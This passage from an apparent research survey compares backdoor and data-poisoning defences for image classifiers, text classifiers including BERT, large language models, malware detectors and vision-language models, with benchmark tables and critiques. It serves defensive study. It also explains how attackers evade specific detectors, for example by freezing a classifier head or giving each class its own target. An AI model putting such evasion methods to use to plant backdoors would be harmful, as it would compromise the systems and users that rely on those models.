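The screen assumes a single target class. If an attacker gave every class its own target, all the classes could have a strong shift and none would stand out from the median. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. The two-group model also allows only one shift per class, so an attacker with a single target might still evade detection by using several triggers that move the features in different directions.

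If a trigger resembles its target class, as Narcissus's does, a mixture of clean images may reproduce the change the trigger makes, and subtracting that mixture would remove the evidence. SCR's main tests do not include Narcissus, so they do not rule this out.

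## Defences other than filtering the training data

Filtering discards every clean image it flags by mistake, and the model still trains as usual on any poisoned images the filter misses. Some defences instead keep most of the data and change how the model learns from it. A customer who receives a finished model can't filter the data or change the training, but can still scan the model for a backdoor or try to remove any trigger from each input before the model classifies it.

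### Learning from data that may be poisoned

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 method, relies on models learning triggers quickly. A patch is easier to recognise than a dog, so the loss on patched, mislabelled images drops abruptly early in training. As *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes it, ABL isolates a few images with the lowest early losses and trains the model on the rest. In the last few epochs, it "unlearns" the isolated images by adjusting the model's parameters to raise the loss on those images. ABL doesn't have to isolate every poisoned image, because unlearning some patched images should also weaken what the model has learned from the others.

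Splitting methods keep the doubtful images but discard their labels. The developer separates these images from those with trusted labels, then trains on both using semi-supervised learning, in which the model also learns from its own predictions for the unlabelled images. If a dog image with a trigger patch loses its false label of "aeroplane", the model will probably predict "dog" from the picture's content, and training on that prediction teaches it not to associate the patch with "aeroplane".

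ASD, the splitting paper's method, starts its trusted pool with ten clean images per class and gradually adds images with a low loss. This leaves out unusual clean images, whose loss is also high. To recover them, ASD copies the model, trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with its original labels, and measures how far each image's loss falls. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly because the trigger is easy to learn, so ASD adds the images whose loss falls least. It then discards the copy.

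*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* introduced DBD, an older splitting method. DBD first learns visual features without using any labels, then trains the final layer on the whole labelled dataset. It uses the resulting losses to choose which labels to keep for a final semi-supervised stage.

Removing labels helps less when the labels are correct. If the defence removes the label "bird" from a patched image of a bird, the model will probably predict "bird" again, and the patch stays paired with the target class. The defence may also keep the label and add the image to the trusted pool, because a model that recognises birds will give it a low loss.

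The 2023 benchmark by Qi and colleagues includes ABL, DBD and three ways of repairing a trained model. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger so that the defender can train the model to ignore it. Fine-Pruning removes dormant neurons and retrains the model briefly on clean data. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the model on clean images to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR, in per cent) on CIFAR-10 after each defence.

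| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BadNets** | 100 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 100 | 2.7 |
| **Blended** | 93.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 11.7 |
| **Input-aware** | 99.3 | 95.8 | 89.3 | 5.1 | 95.0 | 35.1 |
| **ISSBA** | 100 | 99.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| **WaNet** | 93.9 | 22.1 | 2.1 | 90.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| **Label-consistent** | 99.8 | 13.8 | 89.8 | 1.0 | 94.3 | 12.0 |
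| **SIG** | 80.2 | 29.0 | 49.8 | 82.7 | 56.9 | 2.3 |

ABL worked on BadNets and Blended but barely affected the input-aware attack or ISSBA. The number of poisoned images doesn't explain the difference, because the input-aware attack used 150, the same as BadNets and Blended, and ISSBA used 1,000. Zhu and colleagues found that models learn varied triggers less readily, so the loss on these images may not fall early enough for ABL to isolate them. A fixed trigger can cause the same problem if the rule for when it works is complicated. TaCT's patch works only on one source class, and ABL left its ASR at 99.0%.

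ABL did much better in the ASD paper, where it cut the ASR of the input-aware attack to 5.1%. That experiment poisoned 5% of the data instead of 0.3%, and the paper reported the best result from a search over ABL's settings. A real defender would struggle to repeat that search, since measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

DBD's results on the two clean-label attacks fit the argument about correct labels, but the ASD paper reports the opposite for the label-consistent attack. In its test, DBD cut that attack's ASR to 0.1% and ASD cut it to 0.9%. The conflict could be due to a difference in implementation or to the number of poisoned images, which was 1,250 in that test and 150 in the benchmark. The label-consistent attack may also be an unusually easy clean-label attack for a splitting method to stop. Its adversarial noise makes birds hard to recognise, so the model may guess "horse" and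 learn that the patch does not mean "bird". SIG leaves the picture's content intact, so a splitting method does not have this advantage against it.

DBD fails against the input-aware attack in both papers, with an ASR of 89.3% in the benchmark and 100% in the ASD paper. The ASD paper attributes this to the stage where DBD trains the final layer on every label, including the false ones. ASD has no such stage, and it cut the ASR to 1.3% with a clean accuracy of 93.2%. On CIFAR-10, ASD took about three times as long as ABL, while DBD took about 14 times as long.

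Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, argue that a defender doesn't need to separate out all the poisoned images. They train an ordinary model on all the data, then try to change its prediction for each training image by adding adversarial noise of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A patch trigger usually keeps the prediction from changing, so they remove the images whose predictions stay the same. The noise changes the predictions for Blended, WaNet and ISSBA images as easily as for clean ones, so those images stay in the dataset.

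The final model then trains on images with adversarial noise, which disrupts these fainter triggers. In preliminary tests, noise of up to 8 levels suppressed Blended and WaNet but not patches, so the method needs both steps. Zhao and Wressnegger do not list the input-aware attack among those that are easy to suppress. Its triggers differ on every image but are clearly visible, so a trigger's strength seems to matter more than its variety for this defence.

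### Why Neural Cleanse removed two varied triggers

Qi and colleagues measured the ASR after repair and found that Neural Cleanse worked against the input-aware attack and ISSBA. The papers that introduced these attacks both reported that their attack resisted Neural Cleanse, but they tested whether it could detect the backdoor.

The reconstructed pattern may have contributed little to the ISSBA result, since Fine-Pruning and NAD cut the ASR to 0.1% and 2.8% without reconstructing a trigger. Retraining on clean images was apparently enough to erase the backdoor from these models, although Li and colleagues had found that ISSBA resisted Fine-Pruning.

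Retraining alone doesn't explain the input-aware result, because Fine-Pruning and NAD, which also retrain the model, left ASRs of 95.0% and 35.1%. The reconstructed pattern must have helped, probably because the benchmark's triggers were reusable. On road signs, the same repair left an average ASR of 30.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

Neural Cleanse did worst on WaNet and SIG, which change the whole image in ways that a small pattern can't imitate. SIG's correct labels don't seem to be the cause, since the label-consistent attack also keeps correct labels but uses a compact patch, and Neural Cleanse cut its success rate to 1.0%.

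Of the five defences in the table, NAD came closest to protecting against every attack. It reduced the success rate of all but the input-aware attack to below 20%, the level at which Qi and colleagues count a defence as successful. But its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 82% to 87%, compared with about 94% for an undefended model.

### Cleaning images with noise

In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) try to remove the trigger from each image before the model classifies it. They add random noise, then restore the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The defender doesn't need access to the classifier's parameters or training data.

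After t steps of noise, an image x₀ becomes

xₜ = √a x₀ + √(1 − a) z

where z is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. If x_c is a clean image and x_p the same image with a trigger, a standard measure of how easily one could tell their noisy versions apart (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

a ‖x_c − x_p‖² / (2(1 − a))

Adding noise makes pictures with and without a trigger harder to tell apart. A faint trigger changes a picture less, so a little noise can hide it, but hiding a conspicuous trigger takes so much noise that the picture's content would suffer too.

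SampDetox handles the two cases in separate stages. The first adds 20 steps of noise to the whole image and restores it. The second compares the result with the original image. A diffusion model that has never encountered the trigger should restore ordinary content accurately and change the trigger more, so large differences suggest where a visible trigger lies. SampDetox adds up to 120 steps of noise at those places and restores the image again. (The published algorithm multiplies the noise by the similarity at each pixel, which would do the reverse, but the paper's explanation makes the intention clear.)

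The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of triggered images that the backdoored model assigned to their true class after cleaning.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Restored to the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input-aware** | 98.19% | 1.45% | 88.62% |
| **ISSBA** | 95.96% | 1.60% | 86.51% |
| **Label-consistent** | 99.06% | 1.55% | 74.36% |
| **Blended** | 99.51% | 1.96% | 86.65% |
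| **WaNet** | 91.05% | 5.59% | 88.92% |
| **SIG** | 98.50% | 11.03% | 65.06% |

Varying the trigger from image to image gave the attacker little protection against SampDetox, whose first stage alone cut the success rate of ISSBA to 1.61% and that of the input-aware attack to 3.82%. Correct training labels don't protect an attack either, because SampDetox works on test images and doesn't use labels.

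SIG resisted SampDetox most because its trigger is strong and spread out. The first stage barely weakened the waves, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.33%. The second stage had to disturb much more of the image than it would for a patch, which also damaged the object. On Tiny ImageNet, the model classified only 38.1% of the cleaned SIG images correctly, compared with 55.2% of clean images put through the same process. DSA also partly survived SampDetox in its own paper's tests.

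Blurring, one of the simpler methods that Yang, Jia and colleagues tested, cut the input-aware attack's ASR to 2.34%, whereas Nguyen and Tran had found an ASR above 99% after smoothing. Clean accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% both with this blurring and with the lighter smoothing that Nguyen and Tran tried, so a much stronger blur is unlikely to explain the difference. The models may have differed, and a low ASR in one implementation may not hold for another.

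SampDetox also depends on a suitable diffusion model. A model trained on ImageNet restored CIFAR-10 images that had visible triggers much less accurately than one trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the ImageNet model on a few clean CIFAR-10 images largely solved this, but training it on poisoned images might make it restore the trigger too.

### Testing one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which rebuilds only the parts of an image that appear to control the prediction. TRIM divides the image into regions with a general segmentation model, then fills in one region at a time from its surroundings and reruns the classifier. If filling in a small square changes the prediction from "aeroplane" to "dog", TRIM flags that square. It then fills in all the flagged regions of the original image together and uses the classifier's prediction for the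 repaired image.

A model's prediction for a clean image can also depend on a small region, such as a dog's face. TRIM reduces this problem by skipping any region that covers more than 25% of the image, on the assumption that it contains the main object or background. It also stores descriptions of the regions it has tested, so it can recognise a repeated trigger without testing it again. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it needed to fill in only 10.2% of the candidate regions.

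On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 97.17% to 3.30% and that of the label-consistent attack from 99.01% to 1.16%. The clean accuracy of the model backdoored by the label-consistent attack fell from 92.03% to 82.53%. The input-aware attack was the hardest case, and its ASR fell from 98.12% to 16.34%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that input-aware patterns rarely match stored triggers and are harder to isolate by region. The second reason is more convincing. TRIM is supposed to run the full test when a region matches no stored trigger, so a missing match should slow the test down but not let the trigger through. A scattered trigger, however, may cross several regions or lie partly in one that TRIM skips.

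Triggers that cover the whole picture should be harder still, because filling in one region leaves most of the trigger in place. TRIM's results include "Blended" at 6.13%, but the triggers in that comparison are described as 3 × 3 pixels, so this was probably a faint patch rather than a full overlay. The experiments do not include ISSBA, WaNet or SIG. TRIM can also miss two separate triggers if either one alone is enough to keep the prediction the same, although it cut the ASR to 3.45% in the only test with two triggers.

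### Reconstructing a trigger's effect inside the model

The customer may prefer to reject a backdoored model before using it. Non-reusable triggers weaken scanners that reconstruct a pattern of pixels, as Abbasi and colleagues note. Feature-space inversion looks for a common change in the latent representation instead. If h(x) is the representation of a clean image and C is the rest of the network, the simplest version searches for a change δ:

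minimise over δ: Σₓ L(C(h(x) + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖

The first term is small when the same δ sends every clean image to class t, and the second keeps δ small. The defender repeats the search for each class and looks for one that needs an unusually small δ. If input-aware triggers share such a direction, the search can find it even when each trigger works only on its own image.

Even in a clean model, the search can reach any class if δ is large enough, and it may find a δ that does not correspond to any possible image. An attacker might also use several directions, so that no single δ works for every image.

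The best-known version is FeatureRE, by Wang, Mei and colleagues. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own detector on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. FeatureRE found 44.0% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the clean ones. The paper gives an average detection rate of 47.2% for Neural Cleanse, but its detection rates for Neural Cleanse on the four datasets are all above 52% and imply an average of about 56%. Either average is higher than FeatureRE's, so working in feature space brought no overall advantage in this comparison. The totals combine many kinds of trigger, so they don't show which method is better against input-aware ones. FeatureRE also took more than three hours per model on average.

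### Head random probing

Yu and colleagues' detector, HTell, works without reconstructing anything. It tests only the head, the last part of the network, which converts a latent representation into class scores. The backdoor works only if the head gives the target class the highest score for triggered images. Training can achieve this by changing the head as well as the representation, for example by increasing the target class's weights. Yu and colleagues argue that this enlarges the region of latent space that the head assigns to the target class, so random points should land there more often.

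HTell feeds N random vectors directly into the head and averages the probability that each class i receives:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙ,ᵢ

HTell flags a model if the highest class average exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the target. Its random vectors must resemble the network's real representations. Many networks produce only positive values in their last hidden layer, and for most of these HTell draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1. For networks that also produce negative values, it uses a bell curve centred on zero. One architecture needed a variant of the score that gives more weight to strong individual responses.

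In the main test, HTell found 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model. The attacks included ISSBA and the input-aware attack, but the paper doesn't give separate results for them. HTell missed about 47 models. If the ten attacks were used on roughly equal numbers of models, each was used on about 480, so HTell must have found at least 90% of the input-aware ones even if every miss came from that attack.

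HTell needs no images, but its thresholds have to be set using other models. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and a customer with an unusual architecture might not have such a set. Most of the backdoored models in the study were trained at a poisoning rate of 10%. In a separate test with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models at that rate and 43 of 48 at 1%.

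Clean-label attacks may not produce one unusually strong class, possibly because they don't add images to the target class as dirty-label attacks do. At a 10% poisoning rate, a dirty-label attack roughly doubles the number of CIFAR-10 images with the target label, which could enlarge that class's region even without a trigger. To avoid relying on a single strong class, Yu and colleagues used a variant that compares the full set of class averages with those of clean models. It detected 86 of 88 backdoored models, including all 22 with Narcissus and 21 of 22 with SIG, but wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean ones. It also can't identify the target class.

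An attacker who controls training can evade HTell by first training a clean model, then freezing its head and training the backdoor into the earlier layers. This cut detection to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on road signs, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Feeding the random vectors into an earlier layer raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%, but Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who also froze that layer.

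## Head-to-head tests and what they leave out

A filter can find nearly all of an attack's poison in one paper and none of it in another, so results from separate papers are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of training-data filters in the paper that introduced SCR. They tested nine filters on the same poisoned data, with twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. All the models were ResNet-18s, and each filter that needs clean images received 30 per class.

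### Nine detectors on the same data

SAM-Beatrix, the only unfamiliar detector, first trains the trial model to keep its loss low even when its parameters change slightly. This training strengthens the activations a backdoor relies on, and SAM-Beatrix then applies Beatrix. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, information no real defender would have.

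The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for seven of the attacks, with the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, both in per cent. "Missed" means SCAn did not identify the poisoned class.

| Detector | BadNets, 1% | ISSBA, 5% | WaNet, 5% | BAAT, 1% | COMBAT, 5% | Label-consistent, 1% | SIG, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PSBD** | 100 / 11.3 | 100 / 13.5 | 99.0 / 22.7 | 0.2 / 26.4 | 14.1 / 25.8 | 95.8 / 21.9 | 2.6 / 19.3 |
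| **SCAn** | Missed | 95.9 / 0 | 90.0 / 0 | Missed | 97.6 / 0 | Missed | Missed |
| **Beatrix** | 62.4 / 3.9 | 87.9 / 3.2 | 58.4 / 4.6 | 89.6 / 5.1 | 94.5 / 4.5 | 100 / 3.6 | 99.4 / 2.7 |
| **FLARE** | 7.0 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 49.7 | 1.4 / 9.3 | 0 / 20.3 | 0.2 / 21.1 | 100 / 0 | 97.0 / 0 |
| **AGPD** | 70.8 / 0 | 98.4 / 0 | 99.2 / 0 | 0 / 3.3 | 0 / 18.2 | 0 / 15.7 | 100 / 11.6 |
| **Confusion training** | 95.2 / 4.0 | 98.2 / 1.9 | 96.8 / 3.2 | 100 / 4.9 | 90.8 / 1.7 | 100 / 1.0 | 99.4 / 3.3 |
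| **SPECTRE** | 94.8 / 0.1 | 80.4 / 1.0 | 53.6 / 2.4 | 97.0 / 0 | 37.5 / 32.9 | 100 / 0 | 99.8 / 0 |
| **SAM-Beatrix** | 96.6 / 5.0 | 99.5 / 5.0 | 63.7 / 5.0 | 90.6 / 5.0 | 95.6 / 5.0 | 75.0 / 5.0 | 100 / 5.0 |
| **SCR** | 98.2 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.4 | 99.9 / 1.4 | 100 / 2.4 | 100 / 0.7 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 1.7 |

Yang and colleagues count a true positive rate below 80% as a failure. By that standard, eight of the nine detectors caught ISSBA, although its trigger noise differs in every image. FLARE missed it, flagging half of the clean images and almost none of the poisoned ones. FLARE splits the data into two groups and apparently flagged the wrong one.

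The plain BadNets patch defeated four of the nine detectors. BAAT, which combines varied triggers with correct labels, also defeated four, though not the same four. BadNets had only 500 poisoned images in this test, while ISSBA had 2,500, which may be why BadNets was harder to detect than ISSBA.

SPECTRE may have failed on COMBAT because the attack poisoned half of its target class, while SPECTRE assumes that only a minority of a class is corrupt. The published false positive rate of 32.9% is probably a misprint for 3.29%. In all but one of SPECTRE's other results, the rates are consistent with it flagging exactly as many images as the attacker had poisoned. If it did the same here, it flagged 938 poisoned images and 1,562 clean ones, or 3.29% of all the clean images.

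The next table gives the averages over all attacks on each dataset, in the same format. SCAn's misses count as zero, and the SPECTRE average for CIFAR-10 includes the doubtful figure.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PSBD** | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
| **SCAn** | 40.0 / 0 | 65.9 / 0 | 65.7 / 0 |
| **Beatrix** | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
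| **FLARE** | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
| **AGPD** | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| **Confusion training** | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| **SPECTRE** | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| **SAM-Beatrix** | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
| **SCR** | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |

SCR came first on every dataset, but the order of the others changed. SCAn rose from last on CIFAR-10 to third on CIFAR-100, while Beatrix fell from fourth to last.

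Confusion training was especially erratic. It detected every BAAT image on CIFAR-10, 98% on CIFAR-100 and none on Tiny ImageNet. For WaNet, the rates on the same three datasets were 96.8%, zero and 99.6%. It also detected none of the poison on CIFAR-10 from Adap-Blend, one of two attacks that Qi and colleagues built to suppress latent separability, although they had reported at least 94% for both. Qi and colleagues used 2,000 clean images and Yang and colleagues used 300, which could explain the difference. Having too few clean images can't explain the WaNet failure on CIFAR-100, where confusion training had 3,000. The method flags images only in classes that show two distinct groups, so it can miss all the poison if it misclassifies the target class as clean.

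Retraining confirmed that SCR had removed enough poison. The average ASR fell to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on the other two datasets. When Yang and colleagues instead removed the same number of images from each class at random, the average ASR stayed between 59.6% and 93.6%. SCR also averaged at least 98.9% TPR with three other architectures.

The results may be less stable than they look. Yang and colleagues say they averaged ten runs and left out the variation because it was small. But nearly every true positive rate corresponds to a whole number of images, such as 491 out of 500, and an average of ten varying runs often wouldn't. The runs may have reused one trained model for each attack, in which case they don't show how much the results depend on training.

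### Attacks missing from the comparison

The comparison leaves out Narcissus, the input-aware attack and DFST. Omitting DFST matters least, because Tajalli and colleagues found that its poisoned images form a clear group in latent space. It is harder to predict how well filters would detect the input-aware attack, because its cross-trigger images might hide the poison as TaCT's cover images do. SCR found 99.8% of TaCT's poison on CIFAR-10, which is encouraging, but it also flagged about 2,900 clean images, equivalent in number to more than half of one class.

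Narcissus is the most serious omission. SCR might subtract its trigger along with the ordinary content, and the attack needs very little poison. In every test that Yang and colleagues ran, poisoned images made up at least 9% of those with the target label. In the original Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10, they made up 0.5%, or 25 of 5,000. SCR has to estimate a shift that the poisoned images share, and so few of them would give it much less data for that estimate.

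The rule that an attack must exceed 80% ASR contributes to this gap. It sensibly excludes backdoors that the model never learned, but it also excludes attacks that work half the time, which are still dangerous, and it favours settings with plenty of poisoned data. The comparison also covers only attacks with one target class, on images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

All twelve attacks predate SCR, so none was designed to evade it. Yang and colleagues separately test an attack designed against SCR, but the averages do not include it. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defence papers in their review considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

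### How the setup changes the ranking

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The 16 defences included none of the nine detectors in the SCR comparison, so the study can't confirm that ranking, but it does show how much a ranking can depend on the dataset.

The repair method NAD was one of the best defences on CIFAR-100 but ruined the model's clean accuracy on ImageNet. MetaSift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, left an average clean accuracy of only about 12% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it was the only defence that worked, with an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. About 73% of the defence papers in the review used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet.

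The poisoning rate also mattered. After Spectral Signatures filtered CIFAR-100, the average ASR was 41.4% at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 95.3% at 20%. More poison also makes an attack stronger, so the filter doesn't account for the whole difference. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, and a dirty-label attack at 1% adds another 500 to the target class. Above that rate, clean images are the minority in that class, and a filter that removes outliers may remove them instead of the poisoned images.

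Most of the defences did poorly against Narcissus. On CIFAR-100, those that lowered its ASR the most also cut clean accuracy to below 10%. The best compromise, Trap and Replace, left an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. In a separate test, three methods that scan finished models, including Neural Cleanse, detected BadNets models but not Narcissus models.

Results can vary between runs of the same setup. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets test ten times on CIFAR-100, with a 0.5% poisoning rate and a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them. They used each defence's default settings, and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences.

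### Varied wording in text

Triggers for text classifiers can also be fixed or varied. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, compared two attacks that insert a word or sentence with two that rewrite the whole text. One rewrites it in a Biblical style and the other with a particular sentence structure, so the trigger's wording differs in every document.

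The tests poisoned 2% of the training data and kept all labels correct. They also examined whether poisoning texts that are hard for a surrogate model to classify helps the attack, as it does with images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for BERT, a widely used language model, on long film reviews (IMDB, averaging 234 words) and short review extracts (SST2, averaging 19 words).

| Trigger | IMDB, random texts | IMDB, hardest texts | SST2, random texts | SST2, hardest texts |
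|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inserted sentence** | 10.0% | 62.0% | 76.3% | 74.0% |
| **Inserted word** | 6.5% | 93.9% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| **Biblical style** | 81.7% | 99.0% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| **Sentence structure** | 40.7% | 95.3% | 36.3% | 55.3% |

Zhu and colleagues found that image classifiers learn fixed triggers more easily than varied ones. In this comparison, the same was true only for the short texts. With random selection on the long reviews, both varied triggers did much better than the fixed ones, probably because a rewrite changes the whole review while an inserted word changes only a tiny part of it. A trigger's size relative to the input can evidently matter more than whether it varies.

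Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack, choosing the hardest texts instead of random ones raised the average ASR from 42.2% to 67.7%. Part of that gain is probably due to failed training. In one random-selection test, the ASR was zero because the model hadn't learned the task. Its clean accuracy was 49.9% with two classes, no better than guessing. Kirci and Gursoy did not test any filters.

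A backdoor trigger in a large language model can also be a concept with no fixed wording. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover their triggers without the training data. The poisoned examples contained the responses the attacker wanted, so these were not clean-label attacks. For one group of models, the training prompts referred to Joe Biden in several ways, such as "President Biden", but never included the exact phrase used as the trigger at test time.

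One of these models also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an ASR of up to 97%. It had learned a much broader trigger than the attacker intended, covering prominent American politicians. This could help a defender, who would only need to find the right kind of phrase.

Finding a planted trigger is harder without a list of candidates. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 strings by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour, and the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but they had included it in the list. Methods that build a trigger by optimisation never recovered the planted one and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

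### Malware classifiers

A clean-label attack on a malware detector poisons harmless programs with a trigger and leaves their "benign" label in place. The attacker hopes that malware with the same trigger will later pass as benign. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) represent each program as a list of more than 2,000 measurements. Their trigger sets 17 or 19 of these to the same chosen values in every poisoned program.

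With 1% of the training data poisoned, triggers made of rare values had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.9% on the 2018 version of a standard malware dataset and 99.1% on the 2024 version. Isolation Forest, a filter that flags samples that are easy to separate from the rest, found all the poison. When the triggers instead used values that tend to occur together in benign programs, the filter found only 1.1% of the poison in the older data and 10.3% in the newer. These triggers had an ASR of 79.3% on the older data and 98.9% on the newer.

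Spectral Signatures showed the same pattern, finding between 58.7% and 97.7% of the poison from the more conspicuous triggers and less than 10% from triggers with more ordinary values. A fixed trigger with correct labels can therefore evade filters if it resembles clean data, as Narcissus does with images.

Utomo and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but they set Isolation Forest to flag about 2% of samples, so its rate can't have been much higher than that. They changed only the measurements and did not build working programs that produce the changed values.

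### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words, are trained on images with captions or answers instead of class labels. A filter such as SCR, which compares images within a class, therefore has no obvious way to group them.

In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed a clean-label attack that makes such a model describe people as dogs. The trigger is a single noise pattern that the attacker can add to any picture. To plant the backdoor, the attacker uses a diffusion model to edit training images until their features resemble those of a picture with the trigger, but leaves the captions unchanged. The hidden-trigger attack on image classifiers works similarly.

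With 5% of the data poisoned, CBV's attack success rate (ASR) was between 83.6% and 87.7% for four models on two tasks. Older clean-label attacks, including Narcissus, stayed below 15%. This comparison is weak evidence about Narcissus as originally designed, because the Narcissus trigger strengthens the features of one class, and a caption describes much more than a class. TIJO, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger, detected only about 30% of the CBV backdoors.

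*IAG* (2025) uses triggers that vary by image to attack vision-language models on visual grounding, the task of locating an object the user describes. A generator computes each faint trigger from the image and the object the attacker wants the model to select. The target can change from one image to the next, so a defense that searches for a single target class would not fit this attack.

In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) look for a backdoored model's bias towards the attacker's word, which can exist even when the trigger is absent. They blur the visual evidence by adding noise to a clean picture, then score each possible next word y as

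(1 + λ) ℓ(y | noisy picture) − λ ℓ(y | original picture)

where ℓ is the model's own score for the word and λ sets the strength of the contrast. This favours words that the picture doesn't support. The defender collects such words over 100 pictures and flags the model if the most common one is far enough ahead of the second. A clean model's mistakes vary, while a backdoored one might keep seeing dogs.

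The tests covered six attacks on three models, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean versions for each combination. HalluProbe classified between 87.5% and 97.9% of the versions correctly, depending on the combination. For a trigger that shifts an image's colours, its accuracy was at least 87.5%, while none of the five older methods exceeded 77.1%. Neural Cleanse scored between 50.0% and 56.3% on that trigger, compared with 50% for guessing.

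HalluProbe wrongly flagged 5 of the 72 clean models. All six attacks changed the captions or answers in the training data. Guo and colleagues suggest that amplifying the model's mistakes further might expose clean-label backdoors such as CBV, but they did not test this.
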